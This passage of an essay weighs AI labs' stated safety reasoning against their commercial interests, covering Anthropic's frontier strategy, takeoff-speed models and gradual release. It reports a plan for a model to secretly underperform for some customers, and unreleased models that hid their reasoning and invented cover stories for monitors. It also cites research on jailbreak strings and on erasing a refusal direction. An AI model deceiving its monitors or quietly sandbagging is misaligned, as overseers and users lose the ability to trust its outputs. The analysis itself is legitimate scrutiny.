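Anthropic described "a difficult trade-off" in which safety research could speed up the release of dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It added that research alone isn't enough, because someone has to know how to build the findings into real systems quickly.

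Anthropic also said its picture of rapid, transformative AI progress was more likely right than wrong, "but perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development." It argued that the picture was plausible enough to prepare for anyway. It didn't acknowledge a similar possible bias in its claim that safety research needs frontier models, although its business depended more directly on that claim.

Anthropic then described three possible worlds. If AI turns out to be easy to make safe, Anthropic's work brings the benefits sooner. If safety is hard but achievable, the company finds safe methods and spreads them. If safety is practically impossible, it gathers the evidence and raises the alarm. Building frontier models is the right course in all three, which should make a reader wary, because the recommendation then doesn't depend on how hard safety turns out to be. Anthropic did allow one exception,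 writing that in a nearly hopeless world people might have to halt AI progress while they worked on safety. It didn't say what result would show that we were in that world, though it promised commitments that would tie stronger models to safety standards. These commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Defenders of Anthropic's strategy often combine three claims that need different evidence. The access claim is that safety researchers need access to the strongest models. The influence claim is that a company needs a strong market position to change what rivals and lawmakers do. The substitution claim is that if some developer is going to be at the frontier anyway, a careful one is better than a careless one.

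### What outsiders can study

Anthropic's four reasons require different models. Methods that work only on large models require a minimum model size, and models that anyone can download surpassed Anthropic's best 2023 model long ago. Studying how methods change with scale requires models of many sizes, though the newest one shows whether a trend continues. Only the other two reasons, concerns about near-human systems and the need for evidence of danger, require the strongest models available. Researchers need to use those models, but their employer doesn't have to build or sell them.

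Researchers outside frontier companies have done important safety work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, used small open-weight models to find strings of characters that make a model ignore its safety training. The same strings often worked on commercial models that the researchers couldn't inspect. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that each model's refusal of harmful requests depended largely on a single direction in its internal activity. Erasing that direction mostly stopped the refusals.

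The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their behavior, partly supports both sides. Researchers including Amodei published the method in 2017 after testing it on Atari games and simulated robots, so inventing it didn't require a frontier language model. But Amodei then wanted to apply it to a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, which required a larger language model.

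Outsiders have also examined the strongest systems with a developer's permission. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei cited its report when he called for a slowdown. But outsiders have mostly been unable to see how a company trains its models. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators would cover training as well as finished models. If the plan works, the need for access will be a weaker reason for a safety-minded company to build its own frontier systems.

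If open-weight models trail the frontier by about seven months, as Epoch AI estimates for Chinese models, a researcher at a frontier lab can start on a new problem about seven months before an outsider who has only open models. That head start matters a great deal if the problem is dangerous as soon as it appears, but much less if the research takes years.

Amodei's later writing also makes the 2023 case harder to defend. Anthropic argued then that vital research needed the largest models, but in 2026 Amodei argued against a 2023 pause on the grounds that researchers could have learned little from the models of the time about aligning dangerous AI. The two arguments are compatible if frontier research in 2023 was valuable because it developed methods and expertise for later. But then a company that stayed a year behind would have lost less than Anthropic suggested. Both arguments also support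 Anthropic's decision to build larger models in 2023.

### Influence on rivals and lawmakers

Anthropic's leaders call their theory of influence a "race to the top," in which rivals copy good practices because they would otherwise lose staff and customers. For example, Amodei says that when candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

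The best-documented case of possible copying is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Anthropic's account, but Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain the documents' similarities. The British government, for example, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

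If rivals did copy Anthropic, they copied a company that was behind OpenAI at the time. That would support the claim that Anthropic influences its rivals, but not the claim that it has to lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company in another position. He does not estimate how much less powerfully, which is the important question for a company deciding whether to build the strongest model.

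A strong position also helps a company weaken laws. In 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, warned that New York's RAISE Act could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations and posed a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author called this misleading, because the bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their largest models. In 2026 a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no new law, given how many state laws it would override. Mowshowitz also credits the company with bold stands that required large sacrifices. A company's political influence helps safety only to the extent that the company uses it to support laws that would restrain the company too.

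### When a careful developer makes things safer

A careful company that joins the race adds a competitor and leaves the careless ones in place, contrary to the substitution claim. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, an additional competitor raises the risk of an AI disaster.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is r if a careless developer builds the decisive AI and s if the careful one does. Let p be the probability that the careful developer gets there first. Its entry also raises the risk from every developer by x, through added competition, and lowers it by y, through good example. Without the careful developer, the risk is r. With it, the risk is

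r − p × (r − s) + x − y

so its entry makes the world safer only if x − y is less than p × (r − s). The inputs in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | p | r | s | Entry helps if x − y is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer has even odds of winning | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10 points |
| Careful developer is one of four equals | 25% | 30% | 10% | 5 points |
| One of four equals, rivals almost as careful | 25% | 14% | 10% | 1 point |

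The last row shows why a company in Anthropic's position has an interest in thinking badly of its rivals. If they are nearly as careful as Anthropic, even a little added competition does more harm than Anthropic's presence does good. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company justifies pushing the frontier largely by distrusting others to lead, and that this justification weakens as the company thinks better of its competitors. Zarkesh didn't recognize the extent of this "motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

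The gap may be smaller than Anthropic's staff tend to think. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. The argument also suits Benton's new employer, METR, which evaluates AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how quickly its base models were improving, which frontier companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would reciprocate. But OpenAI might also have expected limits based on those figures to favor it.

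Nobody has measured how much harm the added competition did. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers better models to copy and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. A defender can reply that these companies had many other reasons to hurry. The strongest sign that Anthropic's decisions could affect the pace is its choice in 2022 not to release the first Claude, which it trained that spring and kept for safety research. The public boom began when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and it might have begun sooner if Anthropic had released Claude first.

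### From "near the frontier" to leading it

Anthropic explained in March 2023 that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It added that it had begun releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. By November 2026, Amodei was saying that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads. In Zarkesh's account of the shift, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable.

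In November 2025, Mikhail Samin, a critic who urges Anthropic's staff to stop work on general AI capabilities or press for stronger governance, published an account of assurances he says the company broke. He says Amodei often said in private that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, and that two early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, understood this as a commitment. A writer who discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022 came away with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build very strong models for research but release only second-best ones, after a competitor had released something as capable. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier.

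Samin also argues that Anthropic didn't act as if it might be in the nearly hopeless world, though it had said it should. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. The call for a slowdown 14 months later partly answers this criticism, since Amodei was then raising roughly the kind of alarm Anthropic had promised in the 2023 document.

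Readers disputed Samin's account on several grounds. Some Anthropic employees had said earlier that holding back was never an explicit commitment, only the company's practical priority at the time. Another employee replied that Samin had framed many of the citations adversarially, and that private information, which outsiders can't check, contradicted the account. A third respondent thought the piece aimed to lower trust in Anthropic more than to find out what had happened, and disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Perhaps most tellingly, a commenter who thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier still concluded that its leaders had been either dishonest about what they would do or negligently bad at predicting it.

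The sentence published in 2023 expresses a wish, not a promise about future products, and it appears in an explanation of why the company kept some research private. Whether Amodei broke a promise therefore depends on private conversations, and the listeners may have heard more than he meant. He may also have changed his mind, misled them or misled himself. On Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, someone can sincerely expect to hold back and later find a respectable reason for each step forward. The record doesn't establish which of these happened, but Anthropic's stated intentions about the frontier in 2023 were a poor guide to its conduct a year later.

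### Whether safety-minded people should work there

Joe Carlsmith faced this question when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance. He says that frontier companies can do some useful things better than others can, such as setting standards for testing and sharing credible evidence of danger, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thinks this outweighs its contribution to the race, and he feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He writes that he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

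Carlsmith had already accepted a job at Anthropic when he published the argument, and he showed the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it. He took steps to protect his independence, and he included points that don't flatter Anthropic. He is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks is typical at Anthropic, and he suspects he would have pushed harder for regulation than the company did.

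His comparison omits an important alternative. The world could be better with Anthropic than without it, and better still if Anthropic stayed six months behind the leader. Calling the company "net positive" compares having it with not having it, while the frontier claim is about how fast it should go. Carlsmith separates the value of the company from the value of one person's work there. He knows safety researchers at companies he considers more harmful than Anthropic and still thinks they are right to stay.

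In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, argues against staying. He acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that it alone would deploy the technology morally. He also admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue work he loved.

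That confession shows that Bengio has experienced the problem himself, but he also has an interest in people following his advice. In the same letter, he invites readers to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, so anyone who leaves a frontier company on his advice is a possible recruit. He says LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

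The disagreement depends partly on what happens after someone resigns. The company's models may become more dangerous if it hires a replacement who cares less about safety, but resigning may do more good than staying if it makes the public and the remaining staff take the danger more seriously. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about catastrophe, important staff members still at the company publicly endorsed it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The warning carried more weight because it had supporters both inside and outside the company, which would have been impossible if everyone who shared Coxon's worry had already resigned.

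### Decisions that cost Anthropic something

A purely self-serving company would drop its principles whenever they hurt its business. Anthropic's clearest test was a dispute with the Pentagon. Dubach recounts that the Department of Defense wanted to renegotiate terms that barred it from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. In March 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction and called the government's conduct illegal retaliation. The dispute has since become more damaging to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a designation in September by two votes to one.

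The refusal also benefited Anthropic. Amodei says responsible practices attract recruits, and some customers probably admired the stand. Suppose a company guided only by profit would refuse such terms 20 percent of the time, and a company that also cared about its limits 80 percent of the time. A reader who started at even odds should then be 80 percent confident that Anthropic cares about more than profit. But the refusal is weak evidence about motivated reasoning, since people can give up revenue for a principle and still misjudge whether the world needs them at the frontier.

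Amodei's decision to delay a training run bears more directly on the frontier claim. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his announcement that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is about half of it. Zarkesh reports that the company also moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and thinks Anthropic deserves a great deal of credit. Lifland, whose organization advocates a slowdown, considers Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but thinks many years of slower progress are necessary.

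Amodei's refusal to lead OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the frontier claim. In November 2023 OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman and, as Dubach recounts, offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic. He declined both. Dubach considers this the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to prove his sincerity. But by the logic of the substitution claim he should have accepted, because doing so would have put a leader who stresses safety in charge of the leading company and could have removed a competitor. He may have had good reasons to refuse, since OpenAI was in turmoil and Altman returned within days. His refusal shows that he wasn't simply after the biggest job, but not that he was acting on the frontier argument.

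Critics can also be too quick to find self-interest. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that Anthropic's leaders believe their safety arguments but finds it remarkable that each resulting policy is good for business. One such policy was to keep all data from its Fable model for 30 days, including data from business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch misuse, but Stratechery suspected it would eventually train on the data. Anthropic later reversed the policy, and Zarkesh cites the reversal as a case of safety giving way to competition. But if keeping the data had been so good for business, competitive pressure is unlikely to have forced the company to stop, and a critic who calls both the policy and its reversal self-serving could say the same of any decision.

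Stratechery also gives a stronger example. Anthropic announced that Fable would secretly perform worse when people used it to develop frontier language models. The company said it didn't want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be weaker. The policy would also have hindered Anthropic's competitors, and customers couldn't have seen when it applied. Anthropic then agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model, which suggests that the secrecy wasn't essential to safety.

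### The same claim from OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI made the frontier argument before Anthropic existed. In its 2018 charter, it argued that policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, so it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it didn't take safety seriously enough. If OpenAI's leaders now consider Anthropic careful and believe that it is ahead and close to AGI, the charter gives them a reason to help it.

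Elon Musk made the claim while also calling for a pause. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Musk signed it. When he presented xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it was realistic.

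These positions are consistent, since someone in a stag hunt may want everyone to hold back but still race if nobody else does. But Musk's signature is weak evidence of how much he would give up for safety, because signing didn't go against his interests. The proposed limit would have held OpenAI in place while xAI, which had no model yet, could have spent the six months catching up.

OpenAI presented itself as a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic and xAI presented themselves as safer alternatives to OpenAI. The same reasoning led to the founding of all three companies, and each added a competitor to the race, even though at most one of them can be the most careful developer.

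### Answers to the five questions

The claim that safety requires being at the frontier matches Anthropic's conduct almost exactly, since the company cites it as a reason for its own existence. The idea that Anthropic should lead fits that conduct most closely, while the idea that researchers need access to strong models fits it least, because Anthropic could also provide that access by opening its models to outsiders.

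Whether the belief came first depends on how far back one looks. Anthropic's founders held it before they had revenue, but several of them were already building frontier models before they founded a company on the argument that safety required it. Anthropic recounts that they worked out in 2019 how larger models predictably become more capable, and that this team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

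Anthropic's reasons for being at the frontier changed as the company grew. In 2023, when its revenue was about $100 million, it stressed research access and wanted to avoid speeding up the field. In 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion and it filed to sell shares to the public, Amodei stressed the influence of the leading company. New evidence could explain some of this change, but the change closely matches Anthropic's interests. Its seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive but not the wish to believe that their life's work has done good.

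People without a stake have offered only limited support for the argument. During the dispute over Samin's account, an OpenAI employee wrote that he was glad Anthropic exists, because he feared one company controlling AI and valued Anthropic's safety research. His praise for a competitor carries some weight, though he shares the industry's interest in continuing. Zarkesh, who no longer believes that Anthropic's overall effect is easy to justify, still thinks the company is in an extraordinary position to do good. Both comments support having a careful company with influence, but neither supports having it push the frontier.

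Anthropic has accepted some burdensome consequences of its strategy, including hosting evaluators on site and starting its next model later. It has been less willing to say what would prove the strategy wrong. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. He also writes that the company's record validates its strategy, but he doesn't estimate how the field would have developed if Anthropic had stayed a generation behind.

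## Arguments about takeoff speed and gradual release

Takeoff speed, or how quickly AI moves beyond human level, partly determines whether developers can learn enough from one model to make the next one safe. A slow takeoff might give governments years to adjust to each generation of models, while a fast one might give them weeks. OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Mechanize have based sharply different strategies on their beliefs about takeoff speed.

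### What makes a takeoff fast or slow

Tom Davidson built an influential model of takeoff in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the work on AI risk. In this compute-centric model, what AI can do depends on "effective compute," the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that AI able to do all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent. Crossing that gap would take nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold and could reach a hundredfold.

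Growth could be that fast partly because AI speeds up AI research. Davidson guessed that by the start of takeoff AI would have automated 20 to 40 percent of the cognitive work in that research, making progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. But chip production is hard to expand, new researchers take time to become useful, and the tasks AI can't yet do delay the rest, all of which slow takeoff. Davidson gave a 25 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than one year and a 50 percent chance of one shorter than three, but said his numbers were not robust.

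A simple calculation shows how much depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI does all the research and its ability doubles in the first 12 months. The next doubling takes more work, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, but better AI also works faster. If the next doubling takes d times as much work and research is now s times as fast, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ s

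| Work needed, compared with the last doubling (d) | Research speed, compared with before (s) | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 times | 15 months | 33 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 14 months | 21 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability about a thousandfold. Across the first three rows, a modest change in how quickly ideas become harder to find cuts the time for ten doublings from 33 years to less than four. In the third row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and any number of them would fit into four years, so something that the formula leaves out would have to stop the process.

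The last row adds a shortage of computing power for experiments. AI is still doubling in ability, but research goes only 1.3 times as fast because the AI has to wait for results. The shortage could be serious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four AI developers to estimate how far AI labor can make up for scarce computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

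Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI already speeds up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that to sustain the acceleration, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point since coding agents arrived at 9 percent, about 60 percent of what is needed, though the effect appears to be getting stronger.

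That threshold is sensitive to the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the current feedback would already exceed that. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

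Two of the paper's authors work at METR, whose evaluations would be in greater demand if governments feared an acceleration. Their estimate that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining doesn't serve that interest. In a separate note for METR (2026), they write that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

### The acceleration of 2026

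In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers track progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm, called the loss, falls as the model improves. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

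In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed almost three years to lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but would need less than five months at the new one.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of ability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, don't show the same break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers to solve problems, which the loss doesn't capture. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their ability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came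 from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Progress from 2023 to 2025 was therefore faster than the loss suggests, and progress in 2026 may be less sudden.

The break may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once, a small compute overhang inside one company. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a similar explanation for trends in Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because each had begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, AI coders need not have caused either one-time speedup.

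The data also have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord fears the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. Anthropic published its own curve in December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. It adds that the two companies used different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

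Both companies have a stake in how people read these curves, because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but objects that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that companies could switch their efforts to reinforcement learning. Ivanov's independent check, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, supports this objection. Ivanov finds that among models anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If that carries over to frontier companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

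### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

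Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil cofounded Mechanize, and Patel was one of its first investors, so both gain if the company does well. That shared interest cannot explain why they disagree. Patel also earns his living from a show about AI, and dramatic forecasts attract listeners, but he had the same incentive when he expected slower progress.

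A better explanation is that they disagree about how far progress in one field carries over to others. Computers can check a mathematical proof, so an AI can try many approaches and quickly learn which ones work. Some algorithm research is similar, but running a hospital or negotiating a contract is not. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could accelerate in the narrow skills that algorithm research needs without accelerating in the broad skills that the economy needs. In that case, Patel could be right about AI researchers while Erdil is right about full automation. They cannot both be right about every field by 2030, and their dates are specific enough to check later.

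Even Erdil's estimate is uncomfortable for anyone relying on a gradual transition, because few engineers would accept a safety plan with a one-in-five chance of failing within about two years.

### Three strategies and where they came from

Altman also argued for gradual release in the 2023 OpenAI essay that contained the overhang argument. OpenAI wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from their use, so that the public could adapt, lawmakers could write rules, and developers would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right." He argued that nobody could plan safely without seeing the systems in use, because expert predictions had mostly been wrong.

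Experience supports part of the argument for gradual release. Users find failures that a company's own testers miss, and few legislators paid attention to language models until voters were using them. But releases also attract investment and show rivals what is possible, so they can speed up the transition they are supposed to smooth. Frequent releases are also not enough if models improve too quickly. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall by 0.23 in 18 months. That equals the entire drop from GPT-3.5 to the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and 18 months is not long for a legislature to pass a major law.

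In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and looked for misuse along the way. It began selling access to its models in 2020, so its belief in gradual release came before its business. But in 2019 OpenAI treated that belief as a reason to hold back the strongest version, and only later as a reason to keep launching products.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, chose the opposite strategy when he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. This would free their researchers from the pressure to ship something every few months, but the public would get no practice with weaker versions of the company's AI. That matters little if takeoff is fast, because the weaker versions would soon be obsolete,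 but the company gives up years of feedback if takeoff is slow.

In January 2016, long before the company existed, Sutskever wrote to OpenAI's other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He was writing about sharing research, not about releasing products, so the email supports only part of the later plan. The plan also meant forgoing revenue, although investors had valued the company at $32 billion by 2025 without a product.

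In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance. He said that timelines might be long, and that people find very powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. He expected companies to become more cautious and governments to want to act once they saw it. Longer timelines also make it harder to operate without revenue, so the change suits his company. But his second reason doesn't depend on the company's finances, and anyone can check it by comparing how governments behaved before and after ChatGPT.

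Mechanize takes the most relaxed view. Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, formerly colleagues at Epoch AI, founded it in April 2025 to automate all work. It sells AI developers simulated workplaces and coding tasks for training their models. Its founders expect automation to spread through the economy gradually, as AI learns to do one kind of work after another, and doubt that a burst of automated research will suddenly produce superintelligence. Later in 2025 they argued that nobody can prevent full automation, pointing out that civilizations invented farming and cities independently and that several inventors often come up with the same device at about the same time. In their view, a developer can choose only whether to help bring automation about or wait for others to do it.

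Mechanize's founders held their view of takeoff before they started the company. Erdil had coauthored a 2024 study that measured the returns to software research and found them too low for self-sustaining acceleration without help from other feedback. Their argument that automation is inevitable appeared after they had a business to defend, and it is weaker. Independent invention shows that a technology will probably arrive eventually, but not that its date is fixed. If automation could come in 2035 or 2050, people still have a choice worth arguing about. Mechanize also hopes to bring the date forward, which assumes that its own efforts can change it.

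### When the strongest models stay inside

By late 2026, advocates of gradual release faced a situation they had hoped to avoid. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believe their company can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

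Gradual release is supposed to let people adjust to AI about as powerful as the best that exists. If the best models stay inside two companies, the public is adjusting to older ones. Releasing the best models would close the gap, but the argument for gradual release depends on early mistakes being small enough to correct. A model that its own developer cannot contain doesn't meet that condition. OpenAI allowed for this in its 2023 essay, saying it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

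Using the models only internally is the worst option by the argument's own logic. It spares the public some misuse, but the developer can still use the models for AI research, the feedback that makes a takeoff fast. Davidson had warned that a company might prefer this to selling its best AI. Outsiders would then learn little until a much stronger system appeared. Internal use isn't safe either. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

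The premises of gradual release therefore support slowing or stopping the training of stronger models until developers can control the ones they have, while continuing to release models they can control. A defender of internal use could reply that companies can publish test results and incident reports without releasing a model. That would help governments prepare, but it wouldn't give hospitals, schools or software companies any experience with the technology. A defender could also reply that a company may fall behind if it stops alone. That is a reason to seek common limits, but it doesn't make internal use gradual.

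The claims in the Axios report deserve different weight. The claim that an unreleased model is extraordinarily powerful is good advertising, especially for a company like Anthropic that has just sold shares to the public. But Anthropic's unreleased model also proved the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody has to take employees' word for its power. The claim that they cannot control the model goes against the interests of employees who own shares, because it invites regulation and could delay the next product. It therefore deserves more weight, even though Axios' sources are anonymous. Mills also reports that some people's proposed solution is to keep frontier models inside the companies and sell products based on them. That would protect the models from copying and let the companies keep earning money from them, so the conclusion is convenient for the companies and needs stronger support.

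### The five questions applied to takeoff

OpenAI's belief in gradual release closely matches its business, because each step is a product launch. Mechanize's belief that takeoff will be slow also suits its business, though less obviously. Its customers use its tasks to make AI better at programming, and those tasks would be dangerous to sell if automated programmers could set off an intelligence explosion. Safe Superintelligence's original plan fit a company that had nothing to sell, but it ruled out the easiest way to make money.

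In all three cases the beliefs came before the business, though the versions that best suited OpenAI and Mechanize came afterward. Sutskever changed his position most clearly, moving toward release when he saw that timelines might be long. OpenAI's position is changing too. A spokesperson quoted by Mills said the company has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Altman has called for common limits on development. OpenAI's commercial interests don't easily explain these changes, which followed new evidence and may cost the company money.

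Davidson, who had no AI products to sell, agreed with OpenAI that a slower takeoff would be better. But he expected superintelligence less than a year after human-level AI unless people chose to go slower, so he thought they should. His work supports OpenAI's premise, but not frequent releases as the remedy.

OpenAI has been least willing to apply its argument to its own research. The 2023 essay warned that AI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. In October 2025, Altman announced goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher could work on safety, but it could also turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. If OpenAI's leaders want their preference for a gradual transition to count as evidence, they should say what results would make them postpone building it. Mechanize's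 founders could likewise say how much AI would have to speed up AI research before they stopped selling coding tasks.

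## The same test applied to critics, safety groups and other developers

Organizations that warn about AI, test it or fund research on it also gain from particular conclusions. American nonprofits have to publish their tax returns, so outsiders can often measure their interests more precisely than a private company's.

### The charge against MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded in 2000, is the best-known group arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics respond that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the donations funding those salaries would stop if the two men announced that the risk was tiny. They also doubt that either man's experience would be worth much in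 another job.

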